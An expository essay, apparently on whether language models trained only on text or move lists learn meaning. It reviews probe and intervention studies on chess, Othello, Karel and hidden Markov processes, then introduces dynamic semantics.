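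A linear probe has to sort each chess square into one of 13 classes, since a square may be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. On the larger network, the best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on the same network with random weights. Karvonen also used relative labels, training one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's.

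Nobody seems to have calculated a placement floor for chess, but it would probably be high. Most chess moves change only two squares, and the notation names one of them. Many squares stay empty for long stretches, and some pieces never leave their starting squares. The probe's 99.6% is therefore weaker evidence than the same figure would be in Othello, where one move can flip discs all along a row. However, chess notation usually omits the square a piece has left, so a reader still has to infer it.

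The intervention is better evidence. Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, and left the written game unchanged. Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves from the network in each.

| Moves from the 16-layer network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece gone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
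| After the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The 40.5% is low mainly because the unedited network keeps trying to move the missing piece. The edit discouraged those moves and also opened up new ones that the deleted piece would have blocked, such as a queen sliding onto its square. In the bottom row, 92.0% of the moves are legal on the altered board and only 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% must be legal on the altered board alone. However, the edit also weakened the network's record of other pawns, and one move in twelve was illegal on the altered board.

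Human games have features that random games lack, and tracking them can help a network predict moves. Karvonen also found an estimate of the players' skill in a network trained on human games.

### Instructions that change their meaning

Garg's floor tests whether a board could come from the surface of the input. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a test for the other possible source, the probe. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

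Jin and Rinard trained a network of 350 million weights to predict the next token in 500,000 texts. Each text gave five starting grids, the five grids that a program turned them into, and then the program, which was six to ten instructions long. None of the texts showed a grid from partway through a run. When the network was given new pairs of grids at the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote were correct.

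As the network wrote each instruction, a probe used the network's activations to predict where the robot would now be, which way it would be facing and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3% on a combined measure. But the activations might have held only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard call this possibility the syntactic record hypothesis.

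To test this, they changed what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five instructions get new meanings, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read those states from the original activations. A list of instructions is equally compatible with any set of meanings, so if the activations held only a list, a new probe should learn to read the new states about as easily as the first probe learned to read the real ones.

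| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Smaller nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. However, the larger nonlinear probe still scored 76.1 in a language that the network had never encountered, so a probe that powerful can evidently do much of the interpretation by itself. The language with five new meanings may also be harder to follow, which could account for some of the drop. Four of its instructions turn the robot, compared with two in real Karel, so the robot's direction changes more often.

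Swapping left and right avoids that problem, because each program then traces the mirror image of its old path unless an obstacle blocks it. The drop here is small, at most 5.9 points, but one would expect that even if the network had computed every real state, since a probe could read the real state and reflect it.

The growth of this gap over training is more persuasive than its final size, because a probe's own ability would not have improved in step with the network's. Early on, when the network produced repetitive nonsense, probes learned the real and the mirrored language equally well. In the second half of training, the gap widened as the network's programs improved, and this correlation was statistically significant for all three probes.

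The experiment also bears on Bender and Koller's Java example. The pairs of grids in Jin and Rinard's texts work like unit tests, and their network was a standard transformer without the special equipment that Bender and Koller thought a learner would need. It still learned at least part of what the instructions do, as Julian Michael's reply would suggest. But the network had the grids to learn from, and training one on Karel programs alone would be the harder test that Bender and Koller originally set.

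## Is a game position anything beyond its moves?

Li and colleagues called the Othello board a "world" as a way to think about their experiment, and a sceptic can reject that description. If the board is only another way of writing down the moves, a network that recovers it has converted some symbols into others. Accurate probes and successful edits would then not show that the network had come any closer to meaning.

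### Othello as a formal system

In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, the philosopher John Haugeland argued that chess, checkers and Go are formal systems, in which players change one arrangement of tokens into another according to rules. These games are medium independent, so people can play chess with ivory pieces, bottle caps or letters on a postcard, and it is the same game as long as they can tell the pieces and squares apart. The games are also self-contained, because only the position affects what may happen next. Whether somebody stole the chess set, for example, makes no difference to the game. Billiards is not formal in this sense, because a shot depends on the exact positions of the balls, which no short list of symbols can capture.

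In *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, the blogger jacktlab represents a chess position as a string that gives whose turn it is and then the contents of each square. To promote a pawn, a player replaces the pawn's symbol with a blank, replaces the blank above it with a queen, and changes the symbol for the turn. Mechanical replacements like this one can define all the rules of chess. On this view, chess pieces have no meaning apart from their roles in the system.

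Othello works the same way. After D3 and C3, the fourth row is three blanks, a white, a black and three more blanks. When Black plays C4, the row becomes two blanks, three blacks and three blanks. Anyone can work this out from the score sheet and the rules, without a physical board. The sceptic concludes that Othello could never have tested whether a network can learn meaning from form, because the game has nothing outside its form to learn.

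This argument uses "form" in two senses. Bender and Koller mean observable marks or sounds. Haugeland's games are formal because of what stays the same when the marks change. If people can play the same game with discs, postcards or a string of 64 characters, then a position in it is not identical to any of those sets of marks. Medium independence therefore shows that positions are abstract, not that they are form in Bender and Koller's sense. Similarly, the numerals "7" and "VII" name the same number, but few people would infer that arithmetic is about numerals, although formalist philosophers of mathematics have argued for roughly that view.

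### Games with worlds of their own

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a similar objection. They already grant that relations to other words may be all the grounding that "and" needs, so a critic can say the same of a square on a board. They answer that games have, in a manner of speaking, their own "worlds". Pieces, moves and positions are not components of language, and the rules of a game are about these, not the notation. So a network that learns the rules acquires a standard of correctness from outside the notation, even though its training scores only tokens.

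They admit that this looks superficially like learning grammar, and the comparison is a good test of their reply. To predict "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", a network has to identify "keys" as the subject. The phrase doesn't label its subject, but the words and the rules of English determine it, much as the moves and the rules of Othello determine a disc's colour. Hardly anyone would say that grammatical subjects make up a world outside language.

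Without sentences there would be no grammatical subjects, but people could still play Othello if nobody had ever written down a move. Players devised the notation to record games they were already playing. This supports the reply as a claim about Othello, but it helps less with Othello-GPT, whose main training games came from a program.

In a 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the accuracy of the network's board states depends on the "actual game state". The board on the table and the board that the score sheet implies are usually the same, so nobody has to ask which is the actual one. They differ when the scorer makes a mistake.

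### A misrecorded game

Suppose two people play on a real board from the standard starting position while a scorer writes down the moves. A network trained on simulated games from the same starting position receives the list. Black puts the first disc on C4, but the scorer writes D3.

If Black opens a game of Othello on C4 but the move is recorded as D3, the players may not notice. Either move turns the disc on D4 black and leaves White with the same three legal replies, C3, E3 and C5. White plays C3 and Black plays F5, which is also legal in both versions, so the list is now "D3, C3, F5". The actual board has a black disc on C4 and nothing on D3, while replaying the list gives a board with a black disc on D3, nothing on C4, and every other square the same.

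We can work out which board the network will encode without running an experiment. Its activations depend only on its weights and the tokens, so they are the same as if those three moves had really been played, whatever discs are on the real board. If the network encodes a board at all, it encodes one with a disc on D3.

The claim that nothing lies outside the form is false of this game, though it may be true of a game that exists only as a list. On the formal-system view, the position is whatever the list and the rules imply, so the network has made no mistake. But the players would say that the scorer recorded the game incorrectly, and a record can be incorrect only if it is about something other than itself.

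The case is also awkward for the other side. If the actual game state is the arrangement on the table, the network represents that state falsely, which Coelho Mollo and Millière's account allows. But training never scored this network against a physical board. Only the board implied by the moves and rules affected its training, and by that standard the network has D3 right. It would be wrong if it encoded D4 as black after D3 and C3. The games-have-worlds reply therefore provides a standard by which the network can get positions wrong, but it doesn't connect the network to the two people and their discs.

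An expert who saw only the list would also believe that D3 was occupied, so being misled by a bad record does not show that the moves mean nothing to the person reading them. But the expert takes the list as a report about a particular table, and would correct the position on hearing of the scorer's mistake. Nothing in the network's training linked lists of moves to tables.

Some recording errors could be detectable from a network's activations. Suppose Black's second move had been D3 instead of F5. D3 is empty on the actual board, so the move is legal, and the scorer correctly writes it down. The list is now "D3, C3, D3", which is illegal because it uses one square twice. *From States to Dynamics* reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and can tell apart moves to occupied squares, moves that enclose nothing and moves made out of turn. A cruder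 detector, which needs no labelled examples, uses only how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For moves to occupied squares, the figure was only about 60%.

A perfect detector would flag the third entry in this list, even though that entry is correct. The false entry is the first one, which was legal when the scorer wrote it. These methods can only find conflicts between a list and the rules, so they miss false records that break no rules.

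### One list of moves, two boards

Freeborn identifies two "bridge principles" that link Othello-GPT's internal states to a board. One is the convention that assigns each token to a square, and the other is the rule for updating the board after a move. Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato varied both in *MetaOthello* (2026). They define a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for what a move does. They trained small networks of Othello-GPT's design on four games.

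| Game | Difference from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| Classic | None |
| NoMidFlip | A move turns over only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line |
| DelFlank | The starting discs are spread out, a move is legal next to any disc of one's own colour, and enclosed discs disappear |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled |

Suppose Black encloses three white discs in a row. In Classic all three turn black, while in NoMidFlip the middle one stays white. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards. So the moves alone don't determine the board, and the first premise of the objection holds only if "the input" includes the rules as well as the moves.

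Some networks were trained on equal numbers of games from two variants, so their training data included such lists. All the games consist of random legal moves, so the ideal prediction averages each move's probability under the two variants, weighted by how likely each variant is. If the variants are equally likely, and Classic allows ten moves while NoMidFlip allows eight, a move that is legal in both should get a probability of ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/8, or 0.1125. A move that is legal only in Classic should get 0.05. As the game goes on, the weights shift toward the variant that allowed fewer moves at each turn, because it gave a higher probability to the moves actually played. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect match to these ideal probabilities, the mixed networks all scored above 0.98.

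Networks trained on Classic and NoMidFlip kept track of both boards while the list of moves was consistent with either game. They used almost the same directions in their activations for squares on which the games usually agree, and more distinct directions for squares on which the games tend to conflict. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the rules to a few components in layers 4 and 5, and edited these components on lists that did not yet reveal the game. Before the edit, Classic's moves had 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Pushing the components towards Classic raised this to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Since the lists were the same each time, something in the network besides its record of the moves determines which rules it applies.

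When the second game was DelFlank, the network behaved differently. Random DelFlank play rarely produces a list of moves that is also legal in Classic. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 should still be legal in Classic at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On lists that are legal in both games, a probe at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The rules of DelFlank still imply a board for each of these lists, but the network had mostly stopped encoding it, presumably because it was hardly ever useful for prediction. So a network does not always encode a board, even when the board is a function of the moves and rules the network has learned. These results come from small networks, each trained only once.

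### The same game in scrambled tokens

Iago changes the convention but not the rules, so it tests whether the network's representation of the board depends on the particular tokens. In a network trained on Classic and Iago, the probe directions for the two games initially had a similarity of about 0.03, the same as random directions. Chawla and colleagues then found, for each layer, the rotation of the 512-dimensional activation space (not of the board) that best aligned the two sets of directions. This raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions reach 0.68 after the same treatment, because a rotation in so many dimensions has a lot of freedom to improve the fit.

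In a separate test, the researchers fitted a single rotation to activations pooled from all layers. They then gave the network Classic games and applied the rotation at one layer. The network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly when they used any of the first seven layers. The method worked less well at the last layer because the network had already done its calculations in the Classic arrangement.

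If form means the tokens themselves, the network has learned something that two quite different sets of tokens share. This is medium independence inside a trained network, and it fits badly with the idea that a recovered board is only a pattern in one notation. But the 0.98 match is less surprising than it seems. Tokens begin as arbitrary labels, so scrambling them gives the network an equivalent problem, and training can be expected to reach an equivalent solution. The match would have been just as good if the second set of tokens had come from the factory's log of button presses, so this experiment cannot show that the network's states are about Othello.

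### Adding pictures of the board

Showing a network the board might seem to supply what is missing. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model called VisOthello on both moves and pictures. They used 25,657 games between human players from a website and drew the board at every step, producing about 1.56 million images. During training they hid some of the moves, and the model had to fill them in from the remaining moves and the images. They compared it with BERT, a text model trained on the moves in the same way, and with ResNet-18, an image model that saw only the current board.

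| Model, trained from scratch | Legal moves after 1,000 games | Legal moves after 20,000 games | Same move as the player after 20,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (moves) | 89.5% | 92.9% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 62.4% | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| VisOthello (both) | 91.3% | 93.8% | 36.7% |

The pictures raised the share of predicted moves that were legal by one or two percentage points, but with the full training set the text model was better at guessing the move the human player made. The difference inside the networks was larger. After the networks had trained on 20,000 games, a linear probe for the board scored 77.6 on VisOthello and 62.3 on BERT, on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed and false identifications.

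Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn more efficiently with images. But the comparison after 1,000 games is not quite fair, because the part of VisOthello that processes images had already trained on all 20,000 games. When they replaced that part with simple methods of shrinking the image, the share of legal moves fell from 94.0% to about 92%, roughly what BERT reaches without images. The extra training may therefore account for much of VisOthello's small advantage.

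They also rotated the test boards by 180 degrees, which leaves the game unchanged. The image model's rate of legal moves fell to between 28% and 35%. VisOthello, the combined model, and BERT both stayed above 90%, so VisOthello's stability seems to have come from the moves.

The source of the pictures matters most for the dispute about meaning. A program drew them from the move records, so they contain nothing that the moves and the rules do not already imply. With the pictures, the model does not have to calculate which discs have turned. In the misrecorded game, the program would draw a disc on D3, and the picture would repeat the scorer's mistake. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, pictures alone would not supply reference, whatever their source.

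Photographs of the real table, by contrast, might not match the list. One of VisOthello's training tasks was to decide whether a list of moves and a series of images came from the same game. Given photographs, a model with that skill might catch the scorer's error. The improvement would come from having a second, independent source, and a second scorer working separately would do nearly as well.

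### From a closed game to text about the world

Othello-GPT and similar models are enough to refute the claim that prediction can never produce more than statistics about which tokens follow which. This lesson also applies to ordinary text.

Evidence from games doesn't show how often prediction produces more than that from ordinary text, because most text has no explicit rules, no fixed list of things that exist and no definite answer to whether a move succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière call games a special class because they have all three.

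The standard of correctness carries over even less well to text about the world. When two people play by post with no board, writing "C4" puts a disc on C4, so the record cannot fail to match the game. But a report that a bridge has closed is true only if the bridge has closed, and the rules of English cannot settle that. Othello games are rarely misrecorded, whereas text about the world can always be false, even when it is grammatical and consistent with everything before it. In simulated Othello games the record always matches the game, so success on them is no evidence that a network can deal with false reports.

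Ordinary text is also not self-contained in the way Haugeland thought games are. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak imagines a game on an oversized chessboard in which White's remaining pieces end up forming a heart when seen from Black's side. A language model receives the rules and the moves and has to say whether these two players are more likely than others to marry soon. The rules and moves are enough to work out where every piece stands, but not what people mean by a heart.

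## States that the input leaves uncertain

A chess transcript also leaves out how good the players are. Two people of very different strength can play the same forty moves, so a player's rating is not a function of the moves. Premise 1 of the objection is therefore false of skill, and a sceptic who relied on it needs a different response to a network whose activations reveal skill.

### Reading a player's strength

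Karvonen looked for player skill in both chess networks. The games came from the website Lichess, which gives each player an Elo rating (a number that rises with wins and falls with losses), but the networks received only the moves. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but even a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range would be close for most of them. Karvonen then used the probe only to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained one.

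Skill cannot be inferred from a game's moves with 100% accuracy, because strong players sometimes play badly. Karvonen does not estimate the highest accuracy possible, so it is hard to say how much of the available information the network had extracted.

For the intervention, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 high-skill games, did the same for 2,000 low-skill games, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Each version of the network then played 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo. A draw counts as half a win.

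| Win rate of the 16-layer network | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

For the second row, Karvonen suspected that after twenty random moves the network was continuing the game as weak players would. The probe's results supported this, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector restored much of the lost strength, so the network evidently had abilities it was not using.

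Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found something similar in Maia-2, a network that takes a chess position and a rating and predicts the move a person with that rating would make. They chose positions where it blunders at low ratings and plays the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the last layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. This shows that a skill setting can change how a network uses its knowledge of the position without removing that knowledge. It isn't evidence that a network can infer a rating, because Maia-2 receives the rating as an input.

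A sceptic can say that Karvonen's probe measures the quality of the moves so far, not the skill of the player. A chess engine can compute that quality from the moves alone, so the objection would apply after all. The random openings seem to support this, because the probe still gave "low skill" when the moves were generated at random rather than chosen by a weak player.

But a chess coach who saw only the transcript would probably make the same mistake, since in ordinary games bad moves come from weak players. Also, once the position is known, earlier blunders make no difference to which moves are good. Keeping a score of past quality helps a network predict the next move only because something about the player persists from one move to the next, and that is roughly what people mean by skill. A better test, which Karvonen did not run, would take games of equal measured quality and check whether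 the probe could still tell strong players from weak ones, perhaps by their choice of opening.

### Belief states

Nobody knows exactly how confident one should be about a chess player's rating after thirty moves. Researchers therefore turn to artificial processes, for which they can calculate the right answer. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a set of hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. (The term does not imply that the observer believes anything in the ordinary sense.)

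Suppose a chess player is either fresh or tired. A fresh player blunders on 10% of moves and a tired one on 40%. After each move, there is a 10% chance that the player switches condition. We see only a string of letters, B for a blunder and S for a sound move, and we start with even odds that the player is fresh or tired.

The first letter is B. A tired player is four times as likely as a fresh one to produce it, so the probability of "tired" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The player may then have changed condition, which lowers the probability to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second letter is S. The weights are now 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.444 for tired and 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.234 for fresh, so the probability of "tired" is about 0.65, or 0.62 after another possible change. If the letters had come in the order S, B, the final probability would have been 0.69, because the blunder would have been more recent.

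Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update in one line:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting token x while moving from the first to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For a blunder, the "fresh" row of the table is (0.09, 0.01) and the "tired" row is (0.04, 0.36). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.065, 0.185), and dividing by the sum, 0.25, gives (0.26, 0.74), as before.

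A fresh player and a tired one can both produce the string B, S, so no network could determine from it which of them was playing. But the figure of 0.62 does follow from the string, given the rates at which players blunder and change condition. A network would have to learn those rates from other strings.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such a process would represent its belief states. They used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that the process is in a particular hidden state, and every new token moves the point. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

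The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the last layer to the correct belief states. The predicted fractal appeared, even when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief state went with which string, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 and the tired chess player have the same weakness as tests. If the probability of "tired" is p, the probability that the next letter is B is 0.1 + 0.3p, so either number determines the other. A network that predicts tokens well must get the probability of B right, so it is no surprise to find the probability of "tired" inside it. A belief state of this kind would fail the test that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for an "emergent" model.

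The second process, called RRXOR, avoids this. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and starts again. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three is beginning. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is, so the observer's prediction for it is the same in both cases. But the first bit does affect the prediction for the third. If the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1.

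RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the transformer's representations of these states were. The distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next-token prediction. However, the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers pooled the activations of all the layers, which also gives a regression more variables to fit with.

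This supports premise 2 less than it may seem to. The proof that a network must keep such distinctions, like Myhill and Nerode's theorem, applies to machines that carry everything forward in one state. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious", and they cite a hand-built transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

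### Large language models and hidden processes

Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they could not tell whether the network used its belief states. Several groups have since extended the work. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information around the space of beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues ran five hidden processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens. The network represented the processes separately, using about 10 dimensions, whereas a joint record of every combination would take 242.

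In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Most of the processes were newly invented, so the models had to learn them from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations held more information about the belief state than the true next-token probabilities could explain. When the researchers replaced one belief state with another, the predictions moved toward those the new state implied, and inserting a random belief state had no such effect. They have not settled whether the part of the belief that goes beyond the next token affects later predictions.

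Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, conclude that language models do not carry out this updating exactly. Instead, they say, the models use a window of recent tokens and learn from the prompt how to weight them. For the tired chess player, such a window would work nearly as well as the whole string, because the player's condition has probably changed since the earliest moves. Dai and colleagues also recovered accurate belief states from the activations of one model, OLMo-2-1B, but replacing those activations did not redirect its predictions.

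The two studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In Balcells and colleagues' four main examples, their largest model predicted only about as well as a calculation that uses the last 4 to 11 letters. Both groups redirected predictions by editing later layers. Still, Dai and colleagues' result gives the sceptic some support, because a weighted record of recent tokens sounds much more like a statistic of form than a belief about a hidden state does.

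### The objection restated

The hidden state is not a function of the tokens, but for a fixed process the best estimate of it always is. A sceptic can therefore put "the best estimate of the world state" into premise 1 and still argue that, because the estimate is a function of the tokens and tokens are form, the network is only modelling form.

This repair saves the premise but makes the argument too general. A doctor who reads a patient's notes and concludes that pneumonia is 80% likely has computed a function of the notes, given her training. So has a historian who dates a letter from its contents. Any conclusion, including an estimate from the senses, depends on the evidence and on what the reasoner brought to it. If this showed that a conclusion is only about the evidence, the doctor's diagnosis would be about the notes and not the patient's lungs. Bender and Koller wanted to distinguish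 systems that have only form from people, who have more than form, but this argument applies equally to both.

A sceptic could instead argue that the estimate is too poor. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, take the hidden variable to be the meaning M that a speaker intends, which is close to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Their argument starts from an identity:

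H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about M that remains for someone who knows only the utterance U. The first term on the right is what remains for someone who also knows the context C, and the second is what knowing the context removes. Cheng and Cotterell prove that this uncertainty sets an upper limit on how often anyone could recover the intended meaning from any representation of the utterance, even one produced by a perfect learner with unlimited text.

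One test used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and a fifth of the lines omit one. The calculated maximum accuracy for naming the right pronoun was about 93%. A simple rule, which reads the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%, and decoders that used language models' activations did little better.

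A person who sees only the subtitle faces the same limit. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot usually has that. The result is in tension with the original objection, which says a recovered state is no evidence of meaning because the text determines it. Here the text falls short of meaning because it leaves the meaning uncertain. A sceptic who applied both arguments to every state would rule out all possible evidence in advance.

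### The process behind the tokens

The sceptic could better answer that a predictor estimates the state of whatever produces the tokens, which need not be what the tokens are about. Chess moves, for example, carry traces of the player's skill without describing it. Someone who knows no Finnish could learn to tell a child's letters from a lawyer's by word length, and so make a good estimate of a hidden fact about the writer without understanding a word. The sentiment unit in a model trained on Amazon reviews is a similar case. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg include the writers and their emotions in the world behind the reviews, and argue that the unit models the writer's sentiment, not the product.

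Anyone who gives this answer concedes that the network models the source of the form as well as the form itself. But the tokens do not determine the source either. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same strings with the same probabilities, and they expect networks to represent beliefs about the smallest of these models. Either a tired person or a program that switches between two error rates could produce our string of Bs and Ss.

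Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, give a more extreme example. They trained networks on a process that a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The activations mapped linearly onto the states of a qubit. The networks were classical, and the tokens contained nothing to show whether a qubit or an ordinary computer had produced them. The networks had learned a compact way to keep track of predictions.

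Defenders of language models can reply that people's beliefs and desires shape what they write. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats these mental states as the hidden variables behind text. In a toy experiment, he generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten propositions by one of three kinds of author. The first kind accepts one set of propositions, the second another, and the third accepts both, contradictions included. He trained a network to predict the text, and after five propositions, a linear probe on the network identified the kind of author 98% of the time.

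That is close to the best possible result. If the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, an author of the third kind has a 2/32 chance of drawing all five propositions from one set and so looking like an author of the first or second kind. A third of the authors are of the third kind, so even an optimal guesser would be wrong about 2% of the time. Andreas also made the network write like the first kind of author by setting its initial activations to the average for that kind, and 89% of its output then fitted that kind.

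An author's beliefs are much closer to communicative intent than a board position is. But a sceptic can grant that a model represents the author's beliefs and still deny that it represents the world. Andreas says that a network trained on writers who disagree need not hold any belief of its own about a given proposition. If a text argues that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor should continue the argument, whether or not it is true. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) accepts such a limit, treating language as a self-contained universe of texts and counting language models as successful models of that universe.

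How much this helps the sceptic depends on the text. A ship's log and a sea story may both contain the sentence "The wind rose to a gale by noon." The wind helped cause the sentence in the log, so tracking real weather could help a network estimate what produced the tokens there. A novelist invented the sentence in the story. Experiments on hidden Markov processes cannot show which of these cases a language model resembles, because the letters these processes generate do not describe anything.

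## Is tracking a discourse part of knowing what its sentences mean?

Readers of a sea story have to keep track of its events even though the novelist invented them. If the captain goes below and the mate takes the wheel, "the man at the wheel" in a later sentence refers to the mate. Dynamic semantics, a family of theories in linguistics, identifies a sentence's meaning with the change it makes to a running record of what the text has established. If such a theory is right, a network that keeps this record correctly is doing part of what understanding the text consists of, and the fact that the text determines the record's contents is not a criticism.

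### Why two short sentences cause trouble

On an older view, knowing what a sentence means is knowing the conditions under which it would be true. "A man came in" is true if there is an x such that x is a man and x came in, written ∃x(man(x) ∧ came-in(x)). If the next sentence is "He sat down", the same method gives sat-down(x), but this x is outside the brackets governed by ∃x, so it doesn't refer to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) points out that translating both sentences together, as the claim that some man came in and sat down, gives the right result, but requires reopening the first translation to put the second inside its brackets. Yet people understand "A man came in" before they know what follows.

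Two sentences can also be true in exactly the same circumstances and still allow different continuations. Karen Lewis discusses a well-known example in *Do we need dynamic semantics?* A writer who says that Jodie dropped ten marbles and found all of them except for one can naturally add, "It is probably under the couch." If the writer says instead that Jodie found only nine of them, the facts are the same, but "it" has nothing to refer to.

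The linguist Lauri Karttunen suggested in 1969 that a phrase like "a man" can set up a discourse referent, an entry in the record of the conversation that later pronouns can refer back to. A speaker can add "It is black" after "Bill has a car", but not after "Bill doesn't have a car". A discourse referent belongs to this record and is not a thing in the world. Lewis explains in *Dynamic Semantics* that a conversation can have a single woman under discussion, who walked in and sat down, without being about any particular woman.

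In 1978 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a simple model of the record. The context set contains every possible world (every complete way things could be) that fits what the participants in a conversation jointly take for granted. When they accept an assertion, they drop the worlds in which it is false. A year later the philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the plays and the rules determine the score, and the score determines which plays are correct next. Lewis noticed that the rules of conversation are more flexible. If someone mentions "my sister" to people who didn't know the speaker had one, they usually add a sister to the record, whereas a batter who walks to first base too early doesn't earn the walk by doing so.

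In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently developed theories in which a sentence's meaning includes the change it makes to the record. Heim described the record as a file of cards. "A man came in" starts a new card, and "He sat down" adds a line to that card. In Kamp's theory, the record is a discourse representation structure, a list of discourse referents with conditions on them. For the same two sentences, it contains the referent x and the conditions man(x), came-in(x) and sat-down(x).

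Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof showed in 1991 that cards and lists are unnecessary if we change what ordinary logical formulas do. Suppose Tom, Raj and Anna came in, and Raj and Anna sat down. "A man came in" resets the variable x, so it can stand for Tom or Raj. "He sat down" then tests both candidates and keeps only Raj. The text is true because at least one candidate remains.

Veltman's slogan in *Defaults in Update Semantics* is that knowing what a sentence means is knowing how it would change the information state of anyone who accepted it. An information state is the set of situations compatible with the discourse so far. On this view, the meaning of a sentence is a function from information states to information states, called its context change potential.

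### A key, an apple and a chest

Suppose a text is about a key and an apple, each of which may be in a chest, on a table or in your hand. There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible situations, and someone who has read none of the text can't rule out any of them.

| Text | Situations still open |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All nine |
| "The key is in the chest." | Key in the chest; apple in the chest, on the table or in your hand |
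| "The apple is in there too." | Both in the chest |
| "You pick up the key." | Key in your hand, apple in the chest |

The first two sentences only rule out situations. "You pick up the key" describes a change, so in each remaining situation the key moves to your hand. The apple stays where it was, although the sentence doesn't mention it.

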